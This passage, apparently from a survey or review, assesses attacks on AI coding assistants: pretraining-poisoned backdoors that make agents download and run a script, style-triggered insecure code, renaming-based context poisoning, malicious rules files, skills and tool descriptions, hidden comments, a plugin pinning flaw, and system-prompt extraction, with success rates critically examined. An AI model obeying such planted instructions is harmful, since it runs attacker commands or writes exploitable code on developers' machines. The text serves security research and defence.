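The poisoned documents were also much longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the web study averaged 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to estimate the attacker's workload, but 250 short comments probably would not have the same effect as 250 long documents.

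### Planting a command in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, a goal that matters more for coding agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Up to 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, training it first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on automatically marked shell tasks. They assume an attacker who supplies documents and knows nothing about the later training.

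The poisoned documents were of two kinds. Some imitated a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the agent replies with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, as a changelog or forum answer might. The factual documents worked far better. With the largest model and the more effective trigger, they succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent for the imitated conversations. They are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical prose.

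The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string, a row of unusual punctuation marks that the attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with factual documents and 0.1 per cent poison:

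| Trigger | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt had a 1.8 per cent chance on each try, about 44 per cent of prompts would succeed within 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). The measured rate was 10.5 per cent, so a minority of prompts must have triggered the backdoor fairly often while most never did.

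Hu and colleagues justify the 32 tries on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users. But those would be different requests rather than one request repeated. For 32 different requests like those in the test, 44 per cent is the better estimate of the chance that the attack succeeds at least once. A developer who meets the trigger once faces a 1.8 per cent risk. None of these figures is precise, because the single-try rate for the rare string varied from 0.2 to 4.0 per cent across three training runs.

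The triggers themselves probably don't explain the whole gap between their results. For the rare string, the researchers used simple shell tasks and rejected any that asked the agent to download or install something. For the ordinary string, they used setup requests. The example they print asks for a "remote setup script", so a command that downloads a script is somewhat expected in response.

Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, which rules out coincidence. But the reported controls for the poisoned models don't include setup requests without the special path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7 per cent comes from the path and how much from the kind of request. If the kind of request alone can trigger the backdoor, it could also go off during other people's setup work, which would make it easier to discover.

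### Who could publish that much

Judging whether an attacker could place the poisoned text requires converting the percentages into amounts. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens, or about 800 novels. The poisoned documents in the experiments with lower rates averaged about 200 tokens, so 100 million tokens is around 500,000 documents of that length. The lowest rate that produced any hits, 0.0005 per cent, is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, or about four novels.

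One person could publish four novels' worth of text on a few websites, but that text would have very little effect. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts when given 32 tries at each, and in 0.07 per cent of single tries. Every run with 250 documents scored zero. With the ordinary string, the two smaller models still scored zero after full training with 2,500 documents, and the researchers report no such run for the largest. The small number of documents that was enough to produce gibberish is therefore not enough to produce the command.

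It isn't clear that any fixed number of documents would be enough. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave a rate of 20.8 per cent in the 1.7-billion model and 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. Each figure comes from a single run and the noise is large, so these results are too weak to show that the documents' share of the training data is what matters. If it is, an attacker would have to place more text in a larger training set. In the original Dolma dataset, which holds three trillion tokens, a share of 0.1 per cent would be three billion tokens.

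The survival rate for web comments gives a rough idea of the labour, on the generous assumption that a comment works as well as a longer document:

| Poisoned documents in the training set | Best result with about that many | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish after a trigger, but no malicious commands | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| 2,500 | Command for 1.4% of prompts (rare string) | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
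| 500,000 | Command for 92.7% of prompts (ordinary string) or 10.5% (rare string) | 370 million | 12.6 million |

An attacker could post 6,300 comments through ordinary spamming, but site owners would have many chances to notice 12.6 million comments with a common theme. Graf and colleagues measure the effort in pages, not money, but they think automated commenting could easily handle the smallest of these jobs.

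An attacker with better access to the sources of training data could place more text with less effort. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which they put at 0.27 per cent of the Dolma dataset. That would be ample for an attack. But Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, and 6.5 per cent of that is about 0.004 per cent. The same vandalism would therefore be much less useful against Dolma 3. The web study also describes attackers buying lapsed web addresses that published datasets still point to, which gives them control of whole pages instead of just comments.

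All these success rates come from models that researchers poisoned themselves, so they don't measure how often anyone has poisoned a commercial coding assistant. Souly and colleagues say they don't demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack.

### Surviving later training and meeting the trigger

Later training used to be a good reason to doubt that attacks on pretraining would work, but the command backdoor weakens that reason. With the ordinary trigger string, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 per cent after the last. Bigger models were also more vulnerable, with final rates of 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent from smallest to largest.

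Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a preference for one brand over another. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points, and the smallest model kept more of the effect. A fixed command for a particular situation may be harder to remove than a general preference, because ordinary training seldom affects it. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training teaches an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger. Neither study used a model close to the size of a commercial one.

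Hu and colleagues also leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent write subtle flaws to suit each project. Such flaws are much closer to what attackers want from a completion tool, but the evidence that poisoning can produce them still comes from fine-tuning. Later training somewhat weakens attacks on fine-tuning. In one TrojanPuzzle test, removing 4 per cent of the neurons in part of the model and then training on clean files cut the attack's success rate from 55 to 25 per cent.

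The last condition, that the trigger turns up in use, is hard to meet with a rare string. The attacker has to get the string into something the agent reads, and anyone who can do that could plant an instruction there instead, without poisoning a model first. A row of punctuation marks doesn't look like an instruction, so it may get past people and filters that would stop one. But with a success rate of 1.8 per cent per try, that advantage is a weak reason to poison a model.

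Ordinary triggers need no such access, but some are much more common than others. Aghakhani and colleagues searched roughly 240,000 Python files for the code that their attacks target. They found the function for building web pages in 1,345 files (about one in 180), but the one for sending files safely in only 88 (about one in 2,700). TrojanPuzzle also needs the file to contain its telltale word already. The word appeared in 98 per cent of the relevant files for web pages, but in only 37 per cent of those for database queries.

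A trigger can also be too common. A folder called "anthropic" appears wherever a developer has installed Anthropic's Python library, so a backdoor triggered by that name and aimed at Anthropic's own machines might also activate on many others. The attacker would get more victims, but somebody would be more likely to notice the backdoor.

### A developer's style as the trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the developer's code as the trigger. Many teams run a formatter, a program that rearranges code to fit a house style, so the trigger can be present without the attacker touching the developer's files or prompts. In the paper's main experiments, the model writes insecure code when the code around the request has the layout of one formatter, Yapf, and mostly behaves normally otherwise.

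The attack requires much more on the training side. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a secure model for programmers, and so controls the entire fine-tuning set. The attacker first trains the model on more than 100,000 ordinary scripts in five styles to teach it to tell the styles apart, then on between 13,638 and 32,706 examples for each type of weakness, half of them poisoned.

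An early experiment by Tran and colleagues suggests that a much smaller share of poisoned data would not be enough. When they combined the two sets and trained on them together, the model behaved like the original. They attribute this to the small proportion of poisoned examples, which was about 6 to 12 per cent, judging by the set sizes they give. TrojanPuzzle succeeded with 0.2 per cent, but its trigger was a specific piece of code rather than a general style. A style trigger would probably fail for an attacker who could slip only a few hundred files into another company's training set.

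The paper's headline figure is a 95 per cent rate of weak input checking, measured on test scripts written by a model. The rate was 90.9 per cent on real scripts chosen because they involved similar work, and 46.8 per cent on a general sample of real scripts. For flawed database queries, the rate on the general sample was 1.0 per cent. Part of the drop is expected, because many ordinary scripts have no place where the model could make the mistake. But the general sample is closer to the scripts the model would be used on after the attacker published it.

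Tran and colleagues call the attack practical, which is fair as far as the trigger is concerned. Of the 100 most popular Python repositories, they found that 68 per cent of those that qualified for the count enforce a code style, though this figure covers several styles, not just Yapf. The harder condition to meet is that a developer must choose the attacker's model. Vendors normally select the model for commercial assistants, so the attack mainly threatens developers who connect a downloaded model to their editor. The doctored model also performs slightly worse, scoring 80.0 per cent on a standard programming test, compared with 85.4 per cent for the original.

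If an attacker finds users, this attack adds more to what they can do than INSEC does. A malicious plug-in can already run commands on the developer's machine, but a model that only suggests code can't, so planting flaws may be the only harm its publisher can do. How practical the attack is depends more on the share of developers who would install a model from an unknown publisher than on the 95 per cent figure.

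## Judging whether an attacker could place text in what the assistant reads

An attacker who places text in the assistant's context needs much less access than one who poisons training data. The text only has to be somewhere the assistant reads while a developer is working, and doesn't have to get into a training set or survive later training. But that place could be a company's private code or a stranger's web page, so if a paper assumes only "untrusted context", the access an attacker needs is still mostly unspecified.

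For each source of context, an assessor needs to know who can write to it, what review new text goes through, whether the assistant reads it unasked, and whether a person would notice the change. These are the usual answers, though products and settings differ:

| Source | Who can write to it | Review | Does the assistant read it unasked? | Would a person see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own prompt | The developer, and anyone whose text the developer pastes in | The developer's own reading | Always | Usually, unless the pasted text is long or has invisible characters |
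| Shared project files | People with write access, and outsiders whose changes somebody merges | Code review in many teams | Yes: completion tools use open files, and agents open files as they work | Yes, but a harmless-looking change attracts little attention |
| Rules files and skills | The team, or the publisher of a file that a developer imports | Often none for imported files | Rules files and skill descriptions load automatically | Only if somebody reads the whole file |
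| Dependencies (outside packages the project uses) | The package's maintainers, or anyone who publishes a new package | Scans that look for malicious code, not misleading comments | Seldom, mainly when an agent looks up how a package works | Rarely |
| Issues and pull requests (proposed changes) | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | None before posting | When somebody gives the agent the issue, or an automatic process does | Yes, apart from hidden text |
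| Web pages | The page's owner, and often commenters | Usually none | When the agent searches the web or follows a link | Rarely, because only the agent opens the page |
| Plugins | The publisher, or whoever takes over the plugin's repository | Depends on the marketplace | Yes, once installed | Rarely, especially if updates install themselves |
| Connected tools | The tool's operator, and anyone who can send data through it | Usually none for the data | When the agent uses the tool | Rarely |

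Whether an attacker could place text in what the assistant reads also depends on the project. Anyone can open an issue on most public projects, but only staff can do so on a company's private one. When a developer downloads a stranger's project to try it out, the stranger has written every file in it without any review.

Some of these routes are easy to overlook. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matches several routes to flaws reported in products. In the editor Windsurf, instructions in a file's name could enter the prompt. In Cursor, a single unread message could take over an agent that a developer had asked to summarize a public chat channel. The developer had connected a trusted service, but strangers could write to it.

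### A harmless-looking change to shared code

Shared project files are among the harder sources for a stranger to reach, but an insider can attack through them in a way that is difficult to catch. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers a collaborator who changes shared code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming a variable. A colleague's assistant picks up the changed code as context and then writes vulnerable code. The paper calls this "context poisoning", although the attack doesn't involve training data.

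The researchers demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot using a small website built with the Python framework Django. The victim wanted visitors to be able to search a list of questions. With the original code as context, Copilot wrote a database query that kept the visitor's search words separate from the command. The attacker then removed the word "USE" from the name of a setting for raw database queries. Given the same request, Copilot now put the visitor's words directly into the command, which allows SQL injection. This happened consistently over several sessions, and also when the setting was in another file that the victim's file imported. GitHub had fixed this particular case by the time the researchers submitted the paper.

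Štorek and colleagues assume a malicious contributor who has permission to commit changes and whose edit reaches the main version of the project. The attacker also has to predict, perhaps from the issue tracker, what a colleague will build, and to recreate the colleague's setup well enough to test renamings in advance.

The assumption that the assistant will read the renamed code is well supported. The researchers examined seven assistants, partly by intercepting their network traffic. All seven gathered code from the file the developer was working on, six also used other files in the project, and two used code from other projects. None let the developer view, limit or log what it gathered automatically.

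To find a harmful renaming, the attacker runs an automated search. It first tries single renamings and records how confident the model is in each answer, measured as the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

confidence = (1/n) × Σ log P(token t, given the context and the earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. If no single renaming produces bad code, the search combines them, starting with the ones that lowered confidence the most. This works because two renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. Claude's interface didn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers tried only single renamings on that model, without using confidence to guide the search.

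The paper's headline figure is an average attack success rate of 73.20 per cent over eight models. The researchers sent the models prompts designed to resemble an assistant's, rather than testing Copilot or any other product. Each prompt contained a programming task and three solved problems chosen at random from the same benchmark. The average combines results for two different attack goals. On two benchmarks of ordinary programming tasks, an attack succeeded if the new code failed at least one test, and the average was 83.67 per cent. On a security benchmark, an attack succeeded if the code worked properly but failed a security test, and the average was 52.26 per cent.

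(2 × 83.67 + 52.26) ÷ 3 = 73.20

For an attacker who wants an exploitable flaw, the relevant figure is 52 per cent, but it is based on few tasks. The models' pre-attack scores on the security benchmark are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 tasks. The figure covers only tasks that the model first solved correctly and securely. GPT-4.1 did so on 48 per cent of the benchmark, and the attack worked on half of those tasks, so it introduced a flaw in roughly 6 of 25. It did so in about 4 of 25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, like GPT-4.1, is now an old model.

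These successes also took long searches, averaging 4,144 queries for GPT-4.1 and 4,690 for Claude on the security tasks. A success means the search found at least one harmful renaming for that exact task and context. Most renamings presumably do nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that a harmful renaming may not work when the context changes.

Štorek and colleagues call their test conservative because the solved problems were few and mostly unrelated to the task, and because they used a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. At a temperature of 1, the attack's success rate on security tasks against the most resistant model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, rose from 28 to 83 per cent. But when answers vary at random, more than a thousand attempts are likely to produce some insecure code by chance, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the renaming caused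 it. The prompt also included instructions to copy the naming style of the surrounding code and reuse its functions if possible, which probably made the names matter more than usual.

Reviewers would probably also notice some of the renamings. The one in the Copilot demonstration looks like ordinary tidying, but in two of the paper's other examples, a function that writes a welcome message becomes "configuredtargets" and one that builds a web address becomes "collection_measures". The researchers support their claim that the changes look natural with a similarity score, which was above 98 out of 100 on the security tasks, but this shows only that little of the code changed. A reviewer would still want to know why the welcome message function had such a strange name, and the researchers report no test with reviewers.

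Someone with permission to commit changes could add a flaw directly, but with XOXO the attacker's own change is harmless. Reviewers find no flaw in it, and the vulnerable code later appears under a colleague's name. The attack also gives this attacker a capability they lacked, since they can't already run commands on the victim's machine, as the attacker behind INSEC's malicious plug-in can. On a public project, a stranger might even get a renaming accepted through a pull request, which would make the attack much easier.

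### Rules files and skills from strangers

A stranger who can't get a change merged can publish a rules file and wait for developers to import it. Liu and colleagues assume this route in *Your AI, My Shell*. They built a test program called AIShellJack with 314 malicious instructions, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They took five rules files from a popular online collection, added one instruction at a time, and paired each file with a suitable open-source project. The program opened the project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, prompted the agent to reorganize the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran.

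With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of cases, depending on the project. On one of the projects, the researchers compared products and models:

| Product | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
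| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the malicious intent, even if it didn't complete the intended action. The researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share applies to the best result, 84.1 per cent, the rate of completed attacks is about 75 per cent (0.841 × 0.896). Success also varied with the goal. In Cursor's automatic mode, instructions to explore the system worked 91.1 per cent of the time, while instructions to send data out worked 55.6 per cent of the time, though there were only nine of those.

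These tests cover whole products, so they are good evidence of what happens once a malicious rules file is in a project. They provide little evidence of how it gets there, because the researchers put the files in place themselves. Their main evidence that developers import such files is the popularity of the collection, which had 33,100 stars and 2,800 forks (copies made by other users) on GitHub. Developers clearly want ready-made rules, but stars don't measure how many developers import them. An attacker would also have to get a malicious version into the collection or persuade developers to use a copy from somewhere else.

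A developer who read the file would have a fair chance of noticing the instruction. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, the original wording worked 15 times, but it worked once or not at all without the phrases that told the agent to carry out the instruction first. The instruction therefore has to be conspicuous to the model, which makes it conspicuous to people too. The attack relies on developers not reading the long files they import.

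Skills come with even fewer checks. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing one takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review and no digital signature to prove who wrote it. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills reach developers at Transurban, a toll-road company where two of the researchers work. Skills come from public marketplaces and open-source projects, and engineers copy them between internal repositories. The files rarely go through the code review or scanning that the company's internal software libraries receive. Internal copying can spread one careless import through a company, and each new user gets the file from a trusted colleague.

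The same researchers used language models to disguise 471 real shell commands as parts of useful skills, and tested the resulting 2,826 skills on two agents. Google's Gemini CLI tried to run the malicious command in about 96 per cent of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen Code in 72 to 74 per cent. The agents explicitly recognized a danger in 1.99 per cent of all runs. So a malicious skill is likely to work once a developer installs it and gives the agent a task that uses it. Neither this study nor *Your AI, My Shell* measures how often developers import files from strangers, so the earlier calculation for rules files used a made-up figure.

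### Comments in packages and copied code

Developers also bring in strangers' text when they copy code from a forum or install a package. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *TPIA*, hide a comment of about 12 tokens in such code. The attacker chooses a place in the victim's program and the malicious code that should appear there. An automated search then uses the parameters of an openly available model to find the tokens most likely to produce that code. The victim's assistant can use a different model, so the attacker needs white-box access only to the open model.

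On three open models, the attack succeeded in 82.0 to 86.6 per cent of cases on average, compared with 8.4 to 15.0 per cent without it. The researchers then tried the comments by hand in two products, using one of the open models as the stand-in:

| Product | C/C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX | 80.4% | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 67.7% | 90.4% | 74.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 90 per cent for the products "in all threat cases", but only the Python results are that high. The results are still strong for comments that the attacker prepared on another model, but Copilot in 2024 used models that are now obsolete.

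The paper's account of access is weaker. In its Copilot example, the comment belongs to a function that the victim's code uses from another file. This shows that a comment can work from a different file, but not that Copilot would read one inside an installed package. In the survey by Štorek and colleagues, six of the seven assistants used other files in the same project but only two used other projects, so code that a developer copies into the project is a more reliable route than a package. Packages have more reach, however, and *Hidden in the Comments* cites research showing that a single popular package can affect more than 100,000 others that depend on it.

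*Hidden in the Comments* gives the attacker similar routes, including forum answers, libraries and shared repositories. The attacker uses comments to request insecure code in plain English, so they don't need an automated search or a stand-in model. The attack therefore takes less work than TPIA, but anyone who reads the comment can understand it more easily. A TPIA comment is a short string of apparently unrelated words, which a reader might find odd but not recognize as dangerous.

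### Testing a model alone or a whole product

The two papers also differ in what they tested. *Hidden in the Comments* defines its threat model for the whole assistant. A developer makes an innocent request, and the material the assistant has gathered includes a stranger's comment. But the experiments use ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, run outside any product. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out the product's own instructions to the model, the software that selects context, the connection to the editor, and any filter on suggestions.

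Leaving out the product changes what the success rate means. In the experiment, a single prompt contains both the planted comment and a request to complete every part of the code marked "TODO". The planted comment carries a label of this kind and sits where the new code should go. The developer in the threat model never asked the assistant to follow a stranger's comment, but the prompt in the experiment comes close to doing so. The rates of 77 to 92 per cent therefore show that these models write insecure code when an instruction in the code calls for it, but not how often a model would act on a comment that the developer's request doesn't point to.

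The comparison with ordinary tasks is also uneven, because every attack task was a piece of a website that passes a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks left little room for a security flaw. Subtracting the ordinary rate of 2 to 5 per cent would therefore overstate the effect of the comment. The paper acknowledges this and says that a proper comparison would change only the instruction.

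First, a test without the product can't measure whether the comment gets into the context. A completion tool has limited space and selects what looks relevant, so it may leave the comment out. If it includes the comment in one request out of ten, a success rate of 85 per cent in the test becomes 8.5 per cent in the product.

The product also determines where the comment appears. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, tested four older models and found that misleading text worked 62.1 per cent of the time when it was 10 to 50 tokens before the code to be written, and 22.7 per cent of the time at 300 tokens or more. *Hidden in the Comments* reports that its comments worked anywhere in the file, but its prompt tells the model to look for them. A real assistant often puts thousands of tokens between a stranger's comment and the developer's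 request, so Del Orbe and colleagues' results give reason to expect lower success rates in real use. Newer models may handle distance better, which would help the attacker.

A filter on suggestions would reduce the rate further. *Hidden in the Comments* tested several ways of screening the finished code. The best single one, another language model acting as a judge, missed 29 per cent of the vulnerable results, so it would reduce the average rate from about 85 per cent to about 25 per cent (0.85 × 0.29). This is still high, and the estimate is rough because the study used automatic detectors, including the judge itself, to decide which results were vulnerable.

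The AIShellJack results are the best evidence that the product matters. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's commands in 69.1 per cent of cases in Cursor and 52.2 per cent in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two products differed by more than 30 percentage points. The researchers had turned off approval prompts in both products, so the prompts don't explain these differences. Testing either model outside a coding product would not have revealed them.

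The surrounding software can make an attack harder, but it can also give a planted instruction much more power, because an agent can run commands and try again when something fails. In one of the AIShellJack tests, an agent that had been told to look for cloud passwords first searched the whole disk and then narrowed its search to the user's own folders, which a model with no tools could only have written about doing. Gemini CLI's result of about 96 per cent with malicious skills was also measured on a product. It is higher than any rate in *Hidden in the Comments*, though the attacks were too different for a direct comparison.

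Model tests are still good evidence that a kind of text can steer a kind of model. Other researchers can also repeat them exactly, because open models don't change, whereas vendors change their products, as GitHub did when it fixed the Copilot example in XOXO. But a paper that makes a claim about an assistant also needs at least a few tests in the assistant itself, with the planted text in a separate file and an ordinary request that doesn't mention it.

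### How a plugin marketplace can widen access

Some sources seem hard to write to because somebody reviews them first, but such a review can fail even when the reviewer makes no mistake. Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the security company AIR Security published in September 2026, is one example. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

A plugin adds instructions or programs to an agent and is usually stored in its publisher's own repository. The publisher can change it at any time, so a careful marketplace reviews one version and records its unique identifier. The agent is then supposed to install only that version, a practice called pinning. According to AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the recorded version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the repository could make the request return different code while the marketplace's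 record still looked correct.

Because of the flaw, an attacker doesn't have to get malicious code past a reviewer. The attacker can submit a harmless plugin, wait for approval and replace the code later, or take over the repository of a plugin that many people already use. AIR Security says it had earlier found 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. If that is right, taking over an existing repository is a realistic option. But the company sells its own marketplace, which it says the flaw didn't affect, so it has a commercial interest in making rival marketplaces look unsafe.

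The company also calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the user does nothing, but the victim must already have installed the plugin. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that the malicious version arrives without a click only if automatic updates are on. One form of the attack also depends on where the publisher hosts the plugin. AIR Security says that marketplaces could block this form by accepting only plugins hosted on sites that reject a certain kind of name, which in practice means GitHub. So this form doesn't work against plugins hosted on GitHub, although Gemini CLI had a different form that the restriction wouldn't stop. The number of people who use the four agents is therefore a poor estimate of the number who were exposed.

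According to Sakis, by 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed Claude Code and Codex, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI was not going to get one. So the answer in the table's "review" column can depend on which version of an agent the developer has installed. An assessor should ask whether the reviewed code is the same code the agent runs.

### Which sources a stranger can write to most cheaply

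The sources below are ordered by how easily an attacker with no connection to the developer's team could place text in them, starting with the easiest. Ease is the only factor in this order, so a source near the top may still be a poor choice if the assistant rarely reads it.

1. **Issues and incoming messages.** Opening an issue on a public project takes a free account and a few minutes, and the attacker can choose the project. An email or chat message costs no more, but it helps only if the developer has connected an agent to the inbox or channel.
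2. **Web pages.** Publishing a page costs little or nothing. The attacker then has to get a particular developer's agent to open it, which usually means ranking well in searches or placing a link where the agent will find it.
3. **Rules files and skills offered for import.** These are also nearly free to publish. The main cost is persuading developers to choose them, for example by imitating a well-known name. A complete project that a stranger offers for download belongs here too.
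4. **Packages.** Anyone can publish a new package, but a developer needs a reason to install it, and the assistant may never read its comments. Changing a popular package is much more valuable and usually requires taking over a maintainer's account or earning the maintainers' trust.
5. **Plugins in a reviewed marketplace.** The attacker has to build something that works and passes review, or take over a plugin that already has. A flaw like Plugin4Shell removes most of the cost of making a malicious change afterwards. In a marketplace without review, plugins belong with skills.
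6. **The team's own project files.** Somebody on the team has to accept the change. On a public project, a small and useful pull request may be enough, but on a company's private project the attacker needs a job there, a stolen login or a cooperative employee. XOXO, which has one of the most innocent-looking changes, assumes this expensive kind of access.
7. **The developer's own prompt.** Changing it directly requires control of the developer's machine, browser or account. The cheaper alternative is to get the developer to paste in the attacker's text, and then the developer has at least had a chance to read it.

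## Judging what the attacker must know

An attacker who can place text where an assistant will read it still has to decide what to write, and text that takes over one assistant may not work on another. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" cover only the model, so an assessor can learn more by asking separately what the attacker knows about four things: the model's parameters, its answers to queries, the software and instructions around it, and the developer's task.

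| What the attacker may know | Where it is easy to get | Where it is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Hosted models, whose parameters stay on the vendor's servers |
| The model's answers to queries | Open-weight models, and hosted models that anyone can pay to use | Private company tools that only employees can use |
| The software and its instructions | Open-source agents, and to some extent closed products that anyone can install and study | Private company tools |
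| The developer's task | Public projects, where issues and proposed changes show what people are working on | Private projects, unless an insider helps |

An outsider may still be able to work out much of a private tool. If a company built it from an open-weight model and an open-source agent, someone who identifies both can assemble a close copy that lacks only the company's own instructions, settings and fine-tuning.

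### How secret the software is

Two coding agents, Cline and OpenAI's Codex, are open source. Anthropic has accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code twice. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a March 2026 release contained about 500,000 lines of the code, and that an early version had exposed its code in February 2025. The March leak didn't include the parameters of any Claude model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), copies appeared in several GitHub repositories within hours, so withdrawing the release couldn't make the code secret again.

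Attackers can also extract an agent's hidden instructions. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, did this with Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They assume the attacker runs the same version of the agent as the victim, which is easy with a product on public sale. The attacker can extract the instructions from that copy before attacking the victim.

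*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, measured how much the instructions help an attacker. In the attack, the developer connects the agent to a malicious tool whose description contains a hidden instruction to run a certain command. The description has to work whatever the developer asks for. A language model drafts the description, then rewrites it based on how the agent responds to a few practice requests.

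The researchers simulated five agents from their leaked instructions, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, and tested each with 10 commands and 10 requests per command. These are the success rates when the attacker had two practice requests:

| Simulated agent | No instructions | Related public version | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
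| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

A related version of the instructions was as useful to an attacker as the exact text, so an old leak can stay useful after the product changes. The benefit of having the instructions varied greatly between assistants. Most attacks on Cline worked without them, while none of those on Windsurf did.

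A longer search might make up for some of the missing knowledge. With eight practice requests instead of two, the average success rate with the exact instructions rose from 70 to 87 per cent, but the researchers do not report testing the longer search without them. The simulations also left out any defences the products have outside the model. On the five real products, the descriptions from the longer search worked 50 per cent of the time.

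### Renaming attacks and the searches that followed

The white-box and black-box labels entered research on code before most coding assistants existed. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked models that make predictions about code, including one that suggested names for functions. Given a function that sorts a list, this model predicted the name "sort" with 98.54 per cent confidence. When the researchers renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", it predicted "contains" with 99.97 per cent confidence, although the function still did the same thing.

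They found the new name with gradients. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the variable's name, measuring the error as if the attacker's wrong answer were the right one. Call that error L. The model represents a name as a list of numbers, one for each word it knows, with a 1 for the word in use and 0 for the rest. If v(w) is the number for the word w, the attack chooses:

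new name = the word w for which −∂L/∂v(w) is largest

The attack renames the variable to the word that should reduce L fastest, checks the model's answer and repeats if necessary. It produced the answer the attacker wanted in up to 89 per cent of cases, and some wrong answer in up to 94 per cent. Choosing the word requires a model's parameters, but they can be those of a similar model. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker could train such a model to imitate the target, using the target's answers.

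Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, objected that white-box attacks "often lack practicality" because companies usually run their models on remote servers. Their black-box method, ALERT, renames variables, trying only names that should look natural to a reviewer and keeping those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. People in a user study rated its changes 3.95 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.18 for an earlier method.

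ALERT still requires more knowledge than "black-box" suggests. It needs a confidence score with each answer, and the attacker has to know which public model the target was fine-tuned from, because ALERT uses that model to generate names. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls the black-box assumption realistic for the same reason Yang and colleagues do, and its method also depends on the model's output probabilities. Some assistants return only text, which is enough for INSEC but not for these two methods.

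Most of the early targets weren't coding assistants. Chen and colleagues' survey lists 40 attacks that alter the input to a trained model. Researchers tried only four on models that write new code, and three more on models that translate or repair it. Most of the others targeted models that classify code, for instance by looking for vulnerabilities or identifying the author. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to change the label it assigns. An attacker who targets an assistant must get it to write working code with a particular flaw, or to run a particular command. High success rates against classifiers are therefore weak evidence about assistants.

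### Knowing the model and knowing the task

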